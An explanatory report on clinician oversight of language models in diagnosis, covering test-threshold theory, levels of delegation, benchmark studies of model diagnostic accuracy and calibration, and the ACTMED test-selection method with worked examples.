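# Clinician oversight of language models in diagnosis: recommending tests instead of diagnosing alone

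## Diagnosis as a series of tests, and who decides at each step

Diagnosis means finding out which disease, if any, explains a patient's symptoms. Clinicians rarely do this in one step. They ask questions, examine the patient, order a test, reconsider, and often order another. Eventually they stop testing and either treat the patient or send them home.

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT, which are trained on text and answer in text, are one of its newer forms. Given a patient's findings, an LLM can recommend the next question, examination, laboratory test or scan, and it can also name the disease. Researchers and clinicians disagree about how much of either task to give the model and how closely a clinician should supervise its work.

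### The diagnostic loop

The US National Academies' report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle. A clinician gathers information by taking a history, examining the patient, ordering tests or asking a colleague, then interprets it and forms a working diagnosis. This may be a single disease, but more often it is a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the findings, usually ranked by likelihood. The clinician then judges whether the information is sufficient. If it isn't, the cycle starts again with a shorter or reordered list.

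The committee held that clinicians need only reduce their uncertainty enough to choose well what to do next, and that they can start treatment before they are sure. The response to treatment then becomes evidence too. Waiting for proof can be the wrong choice, as in tuberculous meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Growing the bacterium from spinal fluid is the most accurate test for it, but Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* that the culture takes too long to guide the immediate decision, and that almost every untreated patient dies. Doctors therefore have to decide whether to treat based on how likely the disease is.

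Most people will probably experience at least one diagnostic error in their lifetime, the National Academies committee estimates. Part of the problem is the choice of test. Laboratories make few mistakes in analysis, but selecting and ordering tests is a known weak point, partly because there are now so many. In one survey the committee cited, primary care clinicians were unsure which laboratory test to order in about 15% of diagnostic encounters. Test recommendations could therefore meet a real need, whether or not software should also diagnose.

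### What a result does to a probability

Four quantities describe how a test result changes the probability of a disease. The pre-test probability is the probability that the patient has the disease before the result is known, and the post-test probability is the probability afterwards. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

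A test's sensitivity and specificity determine each result's likelihood ratio, the number by which that result multiplies the odds of the disease. The ratio is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) for a positive result and (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity for a negative one. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 91%, and a patient's pre-test probability is 40%. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is 0.90 ÷ 0.09, or 10. A probability of 40% equals odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 6.7, or a post-test probability of 87%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.11 and would lower the same patient's probability from 40% to 7%.

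The probability before the test matters as much as the test does. If the patient's probability had started at 1%, the same positive result would have raised it only to about 9%, and the most likely explanation would still be a false positive. As an example of clinicians getting this wrong, the National Academies committee described a low-risk patient whose false positive on an HIV screening test is taken for an infection. The committee accepted that most clinicians will never do the calculation formally, but recommended the same reasoning as a disciplined way to think about ambiguous cases.

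### When a test is worth doing

Pauker and Kassirer (1980) argued in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* that a test, however accurate, is useful only if its result could change the decision that follows.

Their method starts from the treatment threshold, the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good bets when no further test is available. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the derivation. Let H be the harm of treating someone who does not have the disease, and B the benefit of treating someone who does. Treating a patient whose probability of disease is p has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. These are equal when

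p = H ÷ (H + B)

If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

Once a test is available, that single threshold becomes two. If the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, even a positive result would leave it under the treatment threshold, so the clinician should neither test nor treat. If it is above the test-treatment threshold, even a negative result would leave it over the treatment threshold, so the clinician should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between these two limits, which are about 2% and 69% for the test described above and a treatment threshold of 20%.

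The patient at 40% falls inside that range, and the result settles the matter: treat at 87%, hold off at 7%. The same reasoning indicates when to stop. Suppose a second test of equal accuracy is available, and its errors are independent of the first one's. After a positive first result it has no use, because even a negative second result would only bring the probability down to 42%, still well above 20%. After a negative first result it might be worth doing, since a positive second result would raise the probability from 7% to 42% and reverse the decision. (The sums leave out the cost and risk of the test itself, which narrow the range.)

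Results that look informative can fail this standard. In an example from the National Academies, the probability of disease after an exercise test is 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. A doctor who would treat at 0.76 anyway has no reason to order the test. Relying on a reassuring result can also be dangerous. For tuberculous meningitis, Boyles and colleagues use an illustrative treatment threshold of 2% and a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for a negative rapid test, which puts the test-treatment threshold at roughly 17%. A patient who starts at 30% and tests negative still has a probability of about 4%, twice the treatment threshold, so it would be a mistake to withhold treatment because of the negative result.

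The treatment threshold depends partly on the patient's condition. de Rooij and colleagues report thresholds for inpatients with HIV and possible tuberculosis outside the brain, estimated from the choices clinicians made in written cases. For a stable patient, the treatment threshold was a 79.6% probability of tuberculosis, and a standard rapid test was worth doing when the probability was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the treatment threshold was 3.4%, and the range for testing was 0.08% to 23%. So a stable patient with a 50% chance of tuberculosis should have the test, while an unstable patient with the same chance should start treatment without waiting for it.

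The threshold also depends on values. When researchers calculated the threshold for tuberculosis from the harms and benefits, they got about 2% to 3%. When they asked physicians directly, most answers were between 20% and 50%. One explanation de Rooij and colleagues offer is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by not treating. Neither figure is simply an error. Even if a model estimated every probability correctly, somebody would still have to choose a threshold to decide what to do.

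The threshold model has limits. It assumes one suspected disease and one treatment, but a patient with signs of meningitis may have any of several infections, and a test that cannot change the treatment for one may still change how clinicians look for another. Boyles and colleagues add that some tests provide two kinds of information (the rapid tuberculosis test can also detect drug resistance) and that a confirmed diagnosis may help a patient persevere with long and unpleasant treatment.

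### Four levels of delegation

Each turn of the loop involves several decisions: what to include in the differential, which test to do, how to read the result, and whether to treat, test again or stop. A model can take part in any of these decisions with more or less authority. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the steps with an MRI scan, and the table below extends that example to a model that acts alone.

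| Level | What the model does | Example | If no clinician looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Explains or summarises, without advice | Explains what an MRI scan is | Nothing happens |
| Recommends | Advises on this patient | Advises that an MRI is appropriate | Nothing happens |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the action and waits | Drafts the MRI order and queues it for signature | The order stays in the queue |
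| Acts alone | Carries out the action | Places the order itself | The patient is booked for a scan |

*Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises Sheridan's ten levels of automation, which distinguish a machine that acts only once the user approves from one that acts unless the user vetoes it within a set time. The two may look nearly identical on a screen, but when a busy clinician doesn't respond, the first does nothing and the second acts. This report defines autonomous diagnosis as a diagnosis by software that takes effect without a clinician reviewing it first. That includes a diagnosis that takes effect because nobody objected in time.

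A system can also act alone within set limits. *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), a workshop write-up, includes a level at which a system tells patients to change their dose of blood-pressure medicine under an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only if a safety limit is crossed. PHTI, the US institute that ran the workshop and assesses health technology, found few such systems in practice. Most products on the market displayed readings or made recommendations, and prescribing with no clinician oversight was still hypothetical.

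A hospital can also vary the software's level of autonomy by patient. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes that software act alone for some patients and only support the clinician for others, with explicit criteria for sorting them.

### The position under examination

Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* that current language models should recommend tests for a clinician to review, and should not diagnose alone. The Cambridge researchers built ACTMED, a system in which a language model simulates the possible results of each test so that the software can pick the most informative one. A clinician can refuse or change a recommendation when the context calls for it, and can query the system again with different test results. The researchers describe current models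 as "not yet ready for direct autonomous diagnosis" and think the models may be better suited to decision support. They would also restrict the model to tests that are clinically approved for the suspected condition.

*Beyond autonomy* (2026), an article in a radiology journal, also argues that medicine needs artificial teammates more than artificial doctors, even though it cites a sensitivity of 99.9% for one chest X-ray system.

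Four reasons support the position. The first three draw mostly on Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, and the fourth draws on Ye and colleagues' concern with recording who approved each action.

- A clinician who reviews a recommendation can catch an error before it reaches the patient.
- The clinician has information that the model lacks, such as how the patient looks, what they want and what the hospital can do today.
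- A model that proposes one test at a time exposes its reasoning step by step, so a clinician can see which result moved the probability and by how much.
- When a clinician approves each step, an identifiable person is accountable for it.

The following sections examine each one. All four depend on how clinicians behave as well as on how good the model is. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which users of decision support accepted too many of its suggestions or stopped paying attention to it.

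The original statement may sound better supported than it is. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues compared ways of choosing tests but did not compare a model under clinician supervision with one working alone, so their remark about autonomous diagnosis is a judgment rather than an experimental finding. The word "current" is also out of date, because they ran the experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024.

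The position also combines two separate choices, which task to give the model (choosing a test or naming a disease) and how much to delegate to it. A model could recommend a diagnosis for a clinician to review, or it could order a cheap blood test alone. ACTMED can produce a final disease prediction, though its designers leave the judgment to the clinician. Evidence that models choose tests badly would therefore weaken the case for having them recommend tests, but it wouldn't show that they should diagnose unsupervised. Choosing a good test also doesn't guarantee a good diagnosis. ACTMED starts from a disease that somebody already suspects, and a test chosen to confirm or exclude that disease may do little to reveal one that nobody has considered.

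The case for more autonomy begins with the scarcity of clinicians' time. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues themselves cite a World Health Organization projection of a global shortage of more than 12 million health professionals by 2035. Where no clinician is available, requiring review prevents harm from a model's mistakes but also keeps the model from helping anyone. Participants in the PHTI workshop argued that autonomous software should be compared with the care patients actually get, which for some is no care at all. They gave the example of high blood pressure, which is under control in only about one in four American adults who have it, even though treatment is effective and generally cheap.

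## Deciding what to leave to the model: accuracy with complete and with partial information

A clinician deciding how much of a diagnosis to leave to a language model needs to know how often the model is right, which depends on the stage of the diagnosis. Late in the process, the model has to name the disease that fits the history, examination and test results. At the start, it has only a complaint and a few measurements, from which it has to list the diseases worth looking for. Two large studies from Boston hospitals, both published in April 2026, appear to disagree about how well models handle that early stage.

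### Twenty-one models and 29 written cases

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 vignettes (written patient cases) from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Most of the team works at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, and none was released after 2025.

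Each vignette unfolds in steps. The model reads about the patient and answers questions on the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis, the treatment and miscellaneous topics. The researchers kept earlier questions and answers in the model's context, ran every case three times and collected 16,254 responses. They switched off web search and any optional reasoning setting. Medical students marked the answers against the manual's key.

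The models did best on the final diagnosis, with a success rate above 90% when they had complete information, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. They did worst on the differential, where failure rates often exceeded 80%. Their performance on choosing tests fell in between. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku all scored 12 to 16 percentage points lower on test questions than on final diagnoses. These results count against the view that models should recommend tests and leave diagnosis to clinicians, since on these cases the models were better at making the final diagnosis than at choosing tests.

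Rao and colleagues argue that the models' differentials were weak because models settle too early on one diagnosis, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. Their experiment can't confirm the claim about clinicians, because no clinicians took part.

### What counted as a failure

Press accounts made the 80% figure sound worse than it is. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reported that the models were "unable to provide appropriate differential diagnoses more than 80% of the time", which suggests that four in five lists of possible diagnoses were useless.

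The actual measure is much stricter. The questions were select-all-that-apply, and any question "not answered fully correctly" counted as a failure, so a model had to select every disease in the answer key and none of the wrong options. A model that found four of five correct diseases failed, as did one that found all five but added a wrong one, and one that found none.

A rule like this produces high failure rates even from fairly good answers. Suppose a question offers ten diseases, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%. A question about the final diagnosis leaves less room for error because there is normally only one disease to find, so part of the gap between the two stages comes from the marking.

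The paper also reports average accuracy of between 81% and 90% across all questions, depending on the model. In the researchers' regression, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final diagnoses. The gap would have been at least 70 points if the models had scored above 90% on final diagnoses and below 20% on differential questions. The accuracy figures must therefore give credit for partly correct lists, and on that measure the models are still weaker on differential questions, but by much less.

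Rao and colleagues also introduced a summary measure, the PrIME-LLM score. They plot a model's accuracy in the five kinds of question on the five axes of a radar chart, then divide the area of the resulting shape by the area a perfect model would cover. With evenly spaced axes and accuracies a₁ to a₅, that works out as

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

Scores ran from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. Models optimised for reasoning averaged 0.76, and the rest averaged 0.67. The researchers value the score because it separates models more widely than plain accuracy does, but much of that separation comes from multiplying accuracies together. For example, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% in every category raises the score from 0.64 to 0.81. The score and plain accuracy rank the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98).

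Neither the failure rate nor the PrIME-LLM score measures how dangerous a mistake is. Adding an extra disease to the list may lead to an unnecessary test, while leaving one out may mean that nobody tests for it.

### A reasoning model against physicians

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared physicians with o1-preview and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024 that work through a problem before answering. One of its six experiments used real patients at successive points of care, so it is directly relevant to accuracy with partial information.

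The researchers studied 76 patients from the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave the models and two experienced internists the same text from each patient's record at three points: triage by a nurse, assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Each model and internist could list up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from a model. A list counted as correct if it contained the final diagnosis or something very close to it.

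| Point of care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model's list passed for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two time points.

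Models looked weakest at the early stage in one study and furthest ahead of physicians at that stage in the other. These findings are compatible because accuracy fell with less information for both the model and the two physicians, and the physicians started from a lower level. The studies also marked answers very differently. A list with the right disease and four wrong ones passes in the emergency study but would fail under the rule Rao and colleagues used.

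Although o1 did better than two physicians, its list at triage lacked the right disease for 25 of the 76 patients. Counting a list of five as correct when the disease appears anywhere on it is also a lenient standard. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview included the correct disease 78.3% of the time but put it first only 52% of the time. A clinician who reads the whole list can benefit from the higher accuracy, but software that has to act on one diagnosis gets only the lower.

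The model was also not clearly better at catching the most dangerous diseases. On a set of teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses that appeared in the differential at triage. The median for o1-preview was 92%, but in a quarter of the cases the share was 62% or less, and the model showed no significant advantage over attending physicians, residents or the older GPT-4.

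The researchers also asked o1-preview to estimate the probability of a diagnosis before and after a test, using five primary care cases that 553 practitioners had already answered. Its estimates were about as good as GPT-4's and varied much less than the practitioners'. That consistency would help with the threshold calculations in the previous section, although consistent estimates can still be wrong.

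### Models released in 2026

Studies of newer models have mostly found a larger lead over physicians, but their comparisons are weaker. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, used 150 invented primary care cases in Polish. Each model or physician questioned a simulated patient and decided when to stop. Most of the researchers work for A.I. Doctor Medical Assist. The study mainly tested Doctorina, a commercial system that coordinates several language model components, against four models working alone and eight physicians, three of whom were still in training.

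| | Matched the main diagnosis | Matched the main diagnosis or a listed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 85.0% |

All the models beat the physicians on the main diagnosis. On the looser measure, which also accepts diseases from the reference list of alternatives, the physicians did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This means that when the physicians got the main diagnosis wrong, they named a plausible alternative more often than those two models did. The comparison between the four models and the physicians is less reliable than the table suggests, because reviewers assessed the four models' answers separately from the others.

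In the same study, reviewers also rated the tests that each model or physician proposed. Those ratings correlated only weakly with whether the diagnosis was right, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.27 in every group. A model's diagnostic accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it will choose good tests.

*DoC* (2026) reports a smaller comparison on 60 simulated emergency medical service conversations. A clinician with emergency technician certification read each transcript in stages, as the models did, and either chose a diagnosis or deferred. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol were more accurate than the clinician early in the conversation. The researchers' own trained model was also more accurate when 30% of the dialogue was available, by 70.0% to 61.7%, but was less accurate than the clinician once the dialogue was complete. The clinician's final answers matched the reference in 54 of the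 60 cases. One clinician is thin evidence about clinicians in general, but the pattern resembles the one in Boston, where the model's advantage was also largest when little information was available.

Systems that choose their own tests have outperformed physicians by even larger margins. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as generalist physicians on complex cases.

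### Stopping too early

Some of the errors that models make with partial information come from answering too soon. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models received evidence piece by piece and could submit one of ten candidate diagnoses whenever they chose. The researchers marked the point at which the evidence became sufficient. When a model submitted a wrong answer before that point, they showed it all the evidence up to it and asked again. In 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model, it then ranked the correct disease first, which means it could interpret the decisive finding but had answered before seeing it.

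In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a set of psychiatric cases, the vast majority of the models' diagnoses were premature when the prompt did not mention abstaining. When the prompt allowed abstaining, far fewer diagnoses were premature, but the models also failed to make many diagnoses that the evidence supported.

The order of the evidence also affects accuracy. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), a striking laboratory result early in the case could lead a model to answer immediately. Saving such results for later turns helped avoid accuracy losses of up to 23.3%. A hospital can't arrange its results that way, since some blood tests come back within the hour and some scans take days.

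*EarlyDx* (2026) tests models on the diagnoses from emergency visits, using only evidence available at admission. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's diagnoses that were correct with the share of correct diagnoses it found. The best model scored 0.51 when a specific early finding supported the diagnosis, but only 0.27 when the clues were indirect.

### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

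Early errors would do less harm if models marked uncertain answers as uncertain. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

The better models' stated confidence is fairly close to their accuracy on examination questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave each of six models 2,000 medical questions and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 6.0 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.3 for GPT-5 and 12.7 for GPT-4o, one of the two models in the ACTMED experiments. It varied as much by subject as by model. Averaged over all six models, it was 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine.

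*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested models on incomplete exam questions by replacing the correct option in 500 questions with "insufficient information". GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions, with 83% accuracy and 81% average confidence. On the altered questions, it chose "insufficient information" only 19% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time but was more confident when wrong. The test imperfectly imitates a patient with missing results, because the researchers removed an answer and left all the clinical findings in place. A model that picks the nearest remaining option may be treating the question as badly written.

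Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, came closer to the clinical problem by taking real emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases and withholding different combinations of the examination, imaging and other tests. They sampled many answers from a model at each stage to compare its confidence with how often it was right.

They also showed why ordinary calibration isn't enough. Suppose a model diagnoses a case correctly 30% of the time from the history alone and 90% of the time with all the results. If it reports 60% confidence at both stages, its confidence matches its average accuracy. But a clinician can't use that figure to decide whether to order another test, because it doesn't rise and fall with the evidence.

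In practice, a model's confidence changes only weakly with its accuracy. When Li and colleagues asked one recent model, Kimi K2.6, for its confidence, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in accuracy was 0.25. Training on the measured success rates raised the correlation to 0.47, so training can at least partly fix the problem.

A model's stated confidence on a clinical task may barely help a doctor pick out its errors. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a study of heart attacks on electrocardiograms, Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. ChatGPT's average confidence was lower but also barely changed, from 75.1% when it was right to 72.7% when it was wrong.

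### What written cases leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text. A clinician can also hear that a patient is struggling to breathe, press on the abdomen, or notice that the patient's account doesn't match how they seem. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison excluded such information for both the physicians and the model. The comparison was fair in that respect, but it removed an advantage that physicians have at work.

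Someone also has to write the text the model reads, and that person has already done part of the diagnosis. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the emergency study, lists what the records contained. The triage data included a presumptive diagnosis. The later records added the emergency physician's account of their decision-making, and then the admitting team's assessment and plan. Some of the model's improvement between triage and admission may therefore reflect what clinicians had concluded in the meantime. The experiment can't show how well o1 would diagnose patients no clinician had seen, for whom autonomous diagnosis would be most valuable.

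The study also included only patients ill enough to be admitted to the hospital, so it provides little evidence about people whom an emergency room might wrongly send home. Wei Xing, an academic quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected that the study did not analyze which patients the model got wrong. The model's errors might cluster among older people or those with unusual symptoms, and an average over 76 patients would hide that.

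Published cases raise another problem because a model may have been trained on them. The MSD Manual vignettes are publicly available. For the *New England Journal* cases, Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview's accuracy was 79.8% on cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But those percentages imply only 34 cases in the later group, too few to rule out a modest benefit from memorization. Six other cases had never been public. The model's median score on those was 97%, against 74% for physicians using conventional resources, but with so few cases that difference was not significant either.

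Models can score much lower on real patient records than on teaching cases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* covers 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best of seven models assigned the same level of urgency as the emergency physicians for 61.7% of them. However, triage is a different task from diagnosis, and the standard was the physicians' own rating, so a disagreement wasn't necessarily the model's mistake.

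### Which decisions to delegate, and how far

Rao and colleagues would limit models to "clinician-supervised use in low-uncertainty tasks". This makes sense for software that acts on its own answers, because errors are most frequent when information is scarce. But the emergency results suggest that software that only makes recommendations is more useful when uncertainty is high. The model had the most to add at triage, where uncertainty was greatest and physicians missed the most.

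The best-supported use of the model is to recommend diseases for the differential. A clinician can read five suggestions quickly and dismiss the poor ones. Because o1-preview covered the cannot-miss diagnoses unevenly, clinicians should use the list only to add possibilities, and should not stop looking for a dangerous disease just because the list omits it.

The model should also recommend, rather than decide, the diagnosis once the test results are in. Physicians in these studies were generally no more accurate than the models on the same written information, so the usual argument for review, that physicians are more accurate, is weaker than it sounds. The case for review depends instead on what clinicians can observe directly and on clinicians and models making different mistakes. Evidence that their mistakes differ is limited and not entirely encouraging. In the Polish study, all five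 AI systems got the main diagnosis wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician who took the case was also wrong, so a reviewing physician probably would not have corrected those seven diagnoses.

The clinician should decide when to stop testing. Models often commit to a diagnosis too early, and their confidence follows the evidence too loosely to reveal when this has happened. A model's stated probability can inform the clinician's decision, but software shouldn't end testing because that probability passes a threshold, unless someone has checked the model's probabilities against outcomes for that disease and that stage of the work-up.

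None of these experiments used a model's diagnosis to guide patients' care, so none measured its effect on patients. They can't establish that letting a model diagnose alone is safe, or that it is worse than the care patients would otherwise get. Settling this would require prospective trials, which Brodeur and colleagues call for.

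## Choosing the next test

Once a clinician has a list of possible diseases, someone still has to choose the next test, and a language model can help in two ways. The simple way is to describe the patient and ask the model which test to do. The other is to have the model estimate probabilities and use ordinary software to calculate which test would change them most. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues built ACTMED to do the second and compared it with the first.

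*BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) traces the calculation to PATHFINDER, a 1984 program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. PATHFINDER kept a probability for each disease and chose the observation likely to reduce the uncertainty most. Programs like this needed a table of probabilities linking every disease to every finding. ACTMED gets its probabilities from the language model, so it needs no training data to start on a new disease.

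### One round of the calculation

ACTMED works on one suspected disease at a time and treats it as either present or absent. Each round has six steps.

1. The model reads a short written description of the patient and returns the probability of the disease, p.
2. For each candidate test, the model simulates a result that this patient might plausibly get. In the experiments it did this ten times per test.
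3. The model reads the description again with each simulated result added, and returns a new probability, q.
4. The software measures how far each q lies from p and averages the distances. The average is the test's expected information gain.
5. The software divides the gain by a cost term and recommends the test with the highest score.
6. The clinician does that test or a different one and adds the real result to the description. The next round starts from there.

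The distance in step 4 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a disease that is either present or absent, it is

KL(q ‖ p) = q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

The divergence is zero if the result leaves the probability unchanged, and it grows as q moves away from p in either direction. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Large shifts count for much more than small ones. Moving from 30% to 40% gives a divergence of 0.02 nats, while moving from 30% to 66% gives 0.27.

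If the model simulates M results for a test, the test's expected information gain I and its final score F are

I = [KL(q₁ ‖ p) + KL(q₂ ‖ p) + … + KL(q_M ‖ p)] ÷ M

F = I ÷ ln(cost)

The cost can represent price, invasiveness, delay or a combination of these. Scoring one candidate test took about 20 seconds with GPT-4o, so scoring ten would take more than three minutes unless the simulations ran in parallel.

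### Two tests compared

Suppose a patient has a 30% probability of a disease, and two tests are available. Test A has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and Test B has 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity. These figures are enough to calculate the gain from each test exactly, without simulating results.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result | 41% | 21.5% |
| Probability of disease after a positive result | 65.9% | 83.7% |
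| Probability of disease after a negative result | 5.1% | 15.3% |
| KL divergence, positive result | 0.273 | 0.622 |
| KL divergence, negative result | 0.199 | 0.059 |
| Expected information gain (nats) | 0.229 | 0.180 |
| Cost | 400 | 40 |
| Gain ÷ ln(cost) | 0.038 | 0.049 |

The expected gain is the average of the divergences, weighted by the probability of each result. For test A, that is 0.41 × 0.273 + 0.59 × 0.199 = 0.229 nats. A positive result on test B would be the most informative single finding, but it is fairly unlikely, so test A has the higher expected gain, although test B is the better choice once costs are included.

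The logarithm greatly reduces the effect of cost. Test A costs ten times as much as test B, but its cost term is only 1.6 times as large. *EvoClinician* (2026) instead divides information gain by the cost itself, which would give B a score almost eight times as high as A's.

Using the logarithm also means that the ranking can depend on the currency. If the costs above are in dollars and a hospital converts them to yen at 150 to the dollar, they become 60,000 and 6,000, and test A scores higher, at 0.0208 to 0.0206. Dividing by the plain cost avoids this. None of this affected the published results, because Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues gave every test the same cost. They explain that realistic costs would have required expert clinical input. Their experiments therefore did not test the proposed cost term.

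### When to stop

ACTMED stops when no remaining test has a large enough expected gain. The rule treats a probability of 50% as the line between "disease" and "no disease". It takes the distance from the current probability to that line, δ = |p − 0.5|, and uses a setting γ, between 0 and 1, to define a target probability:

q* = 0.5 ± γδ

A test is worth doing if I ≥ KL(q* ‖ p).

The formula's sign is ambiguous. If the target stays on the same side of 50% as the patient's probability, p, a higher γ makes further testing easier to justify, but in the experiments a higher γ led to fewer tests. The researchers describe γ as the share of the distance to 50% that a test must cover. That would make the target p + γ(0.5 − p), which fits the results.

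On that reading, with γ at 0.5, the patient at 30% has a target of 40%, and a test needs an expected gain of at least 0.023 nats. Both tests are well above that minimum. Suppose the patient has test A first and the two tests' errors are independent. If the result is positive, the probability rises to 66% and test B's expected gain is 0.167, above the new minimum of 0.014, so testing continues. If the result is negative, the probability falls to 5% and test B's expected gain is 0.051, below the new minimum of 0.270, so testing stops.

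The rule seems sensible but has two weaknesses. First, an average can hide a rare, decisive result. Suppose a patient has a 5% probability of disease and the available test has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%. A positive result would raise the probability to 76%, but only about 4% of such patients would test positive, so the expected gain is 0.080 nats and the rule would end testing. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues describe the stopping point as one where no further information would alter the prediction "regardless of outcome", but their formula doesn't guarantee that.

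The other weakness is that the 50% cutoff isn't based on when treatment should start. With the illustrative treatment threshold of 2% for tuberculous meningitis, a patient with a 5% probability of the disease should start treatment, yet the rule could end testing at that point and class the patient as healthy. Replacing 0.5 with the treatment threshold would fix this, and the formula would work just as well.

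Even a flawed rule may be better than leaving the decision to the model. Models can fail to stop as well as commit too early. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a Qwen model requested more information in half of the cases where it had already seen everything. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. When Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) switched on the reasoning mode of seven models in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, the share of cases with a premature diagnosis rose to between 94% and 99.7%. They got better results when a separate control program, rather than the model, decided whether to accept a diagnosis, by checking the evidence the model cited. Together with a reference file on telling similar diseases apart, the program raised accuracy by 12 to 51 percentage points across five models.

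### Results with GPT-4o

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested ACTMED on three public datasets with about 1,000 patients: 157 for chronic kidney disease, 112 for hepatitis C and 768 for diabetes. They also adapted 114 cases (110 according to their appendix) from AgentClinic, a collection of simulated patient encounters, and edited the laboratory values to create a healthy counterpart of each. The model started with basic facts such as the patient's age and could then see three test results.

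The researchers compared ACTMED with the same model choosing tests unaided, three tests the model had picked in advance for every patient, three random tests, and a model that saw every result. These are the accuracies for GPT-4o.

| How the tests were chosen | Kidney disease | Hepatitis C | Diabetes | AgentClinic cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTMED | 99.9% | 83.9% | 66.8% | 74.6% |
| Model's unaided choice | 99.9% | 72.9% | 55.0% | 68.1% |
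| Same three tests for everybody | 99.9% | 75.7% | 54.8% | 72.3% |
| Three random tests | 99.5% | 65.7% | 58.1% | 64.0% |
| All tests | 100% | 80.7% | 59.2% | 71.9% |

The kidney disease task was too easy to show a difference between the methods. On the other three tasks, ACTMED beat the unaided model by 6 to 12 percentage points. The unaided model tended to pick the same few tests regardless of the patient, and for diabetes it almost always chose glucose, insulin and body mass index. ACTMED's choices varied more from patient to patient.

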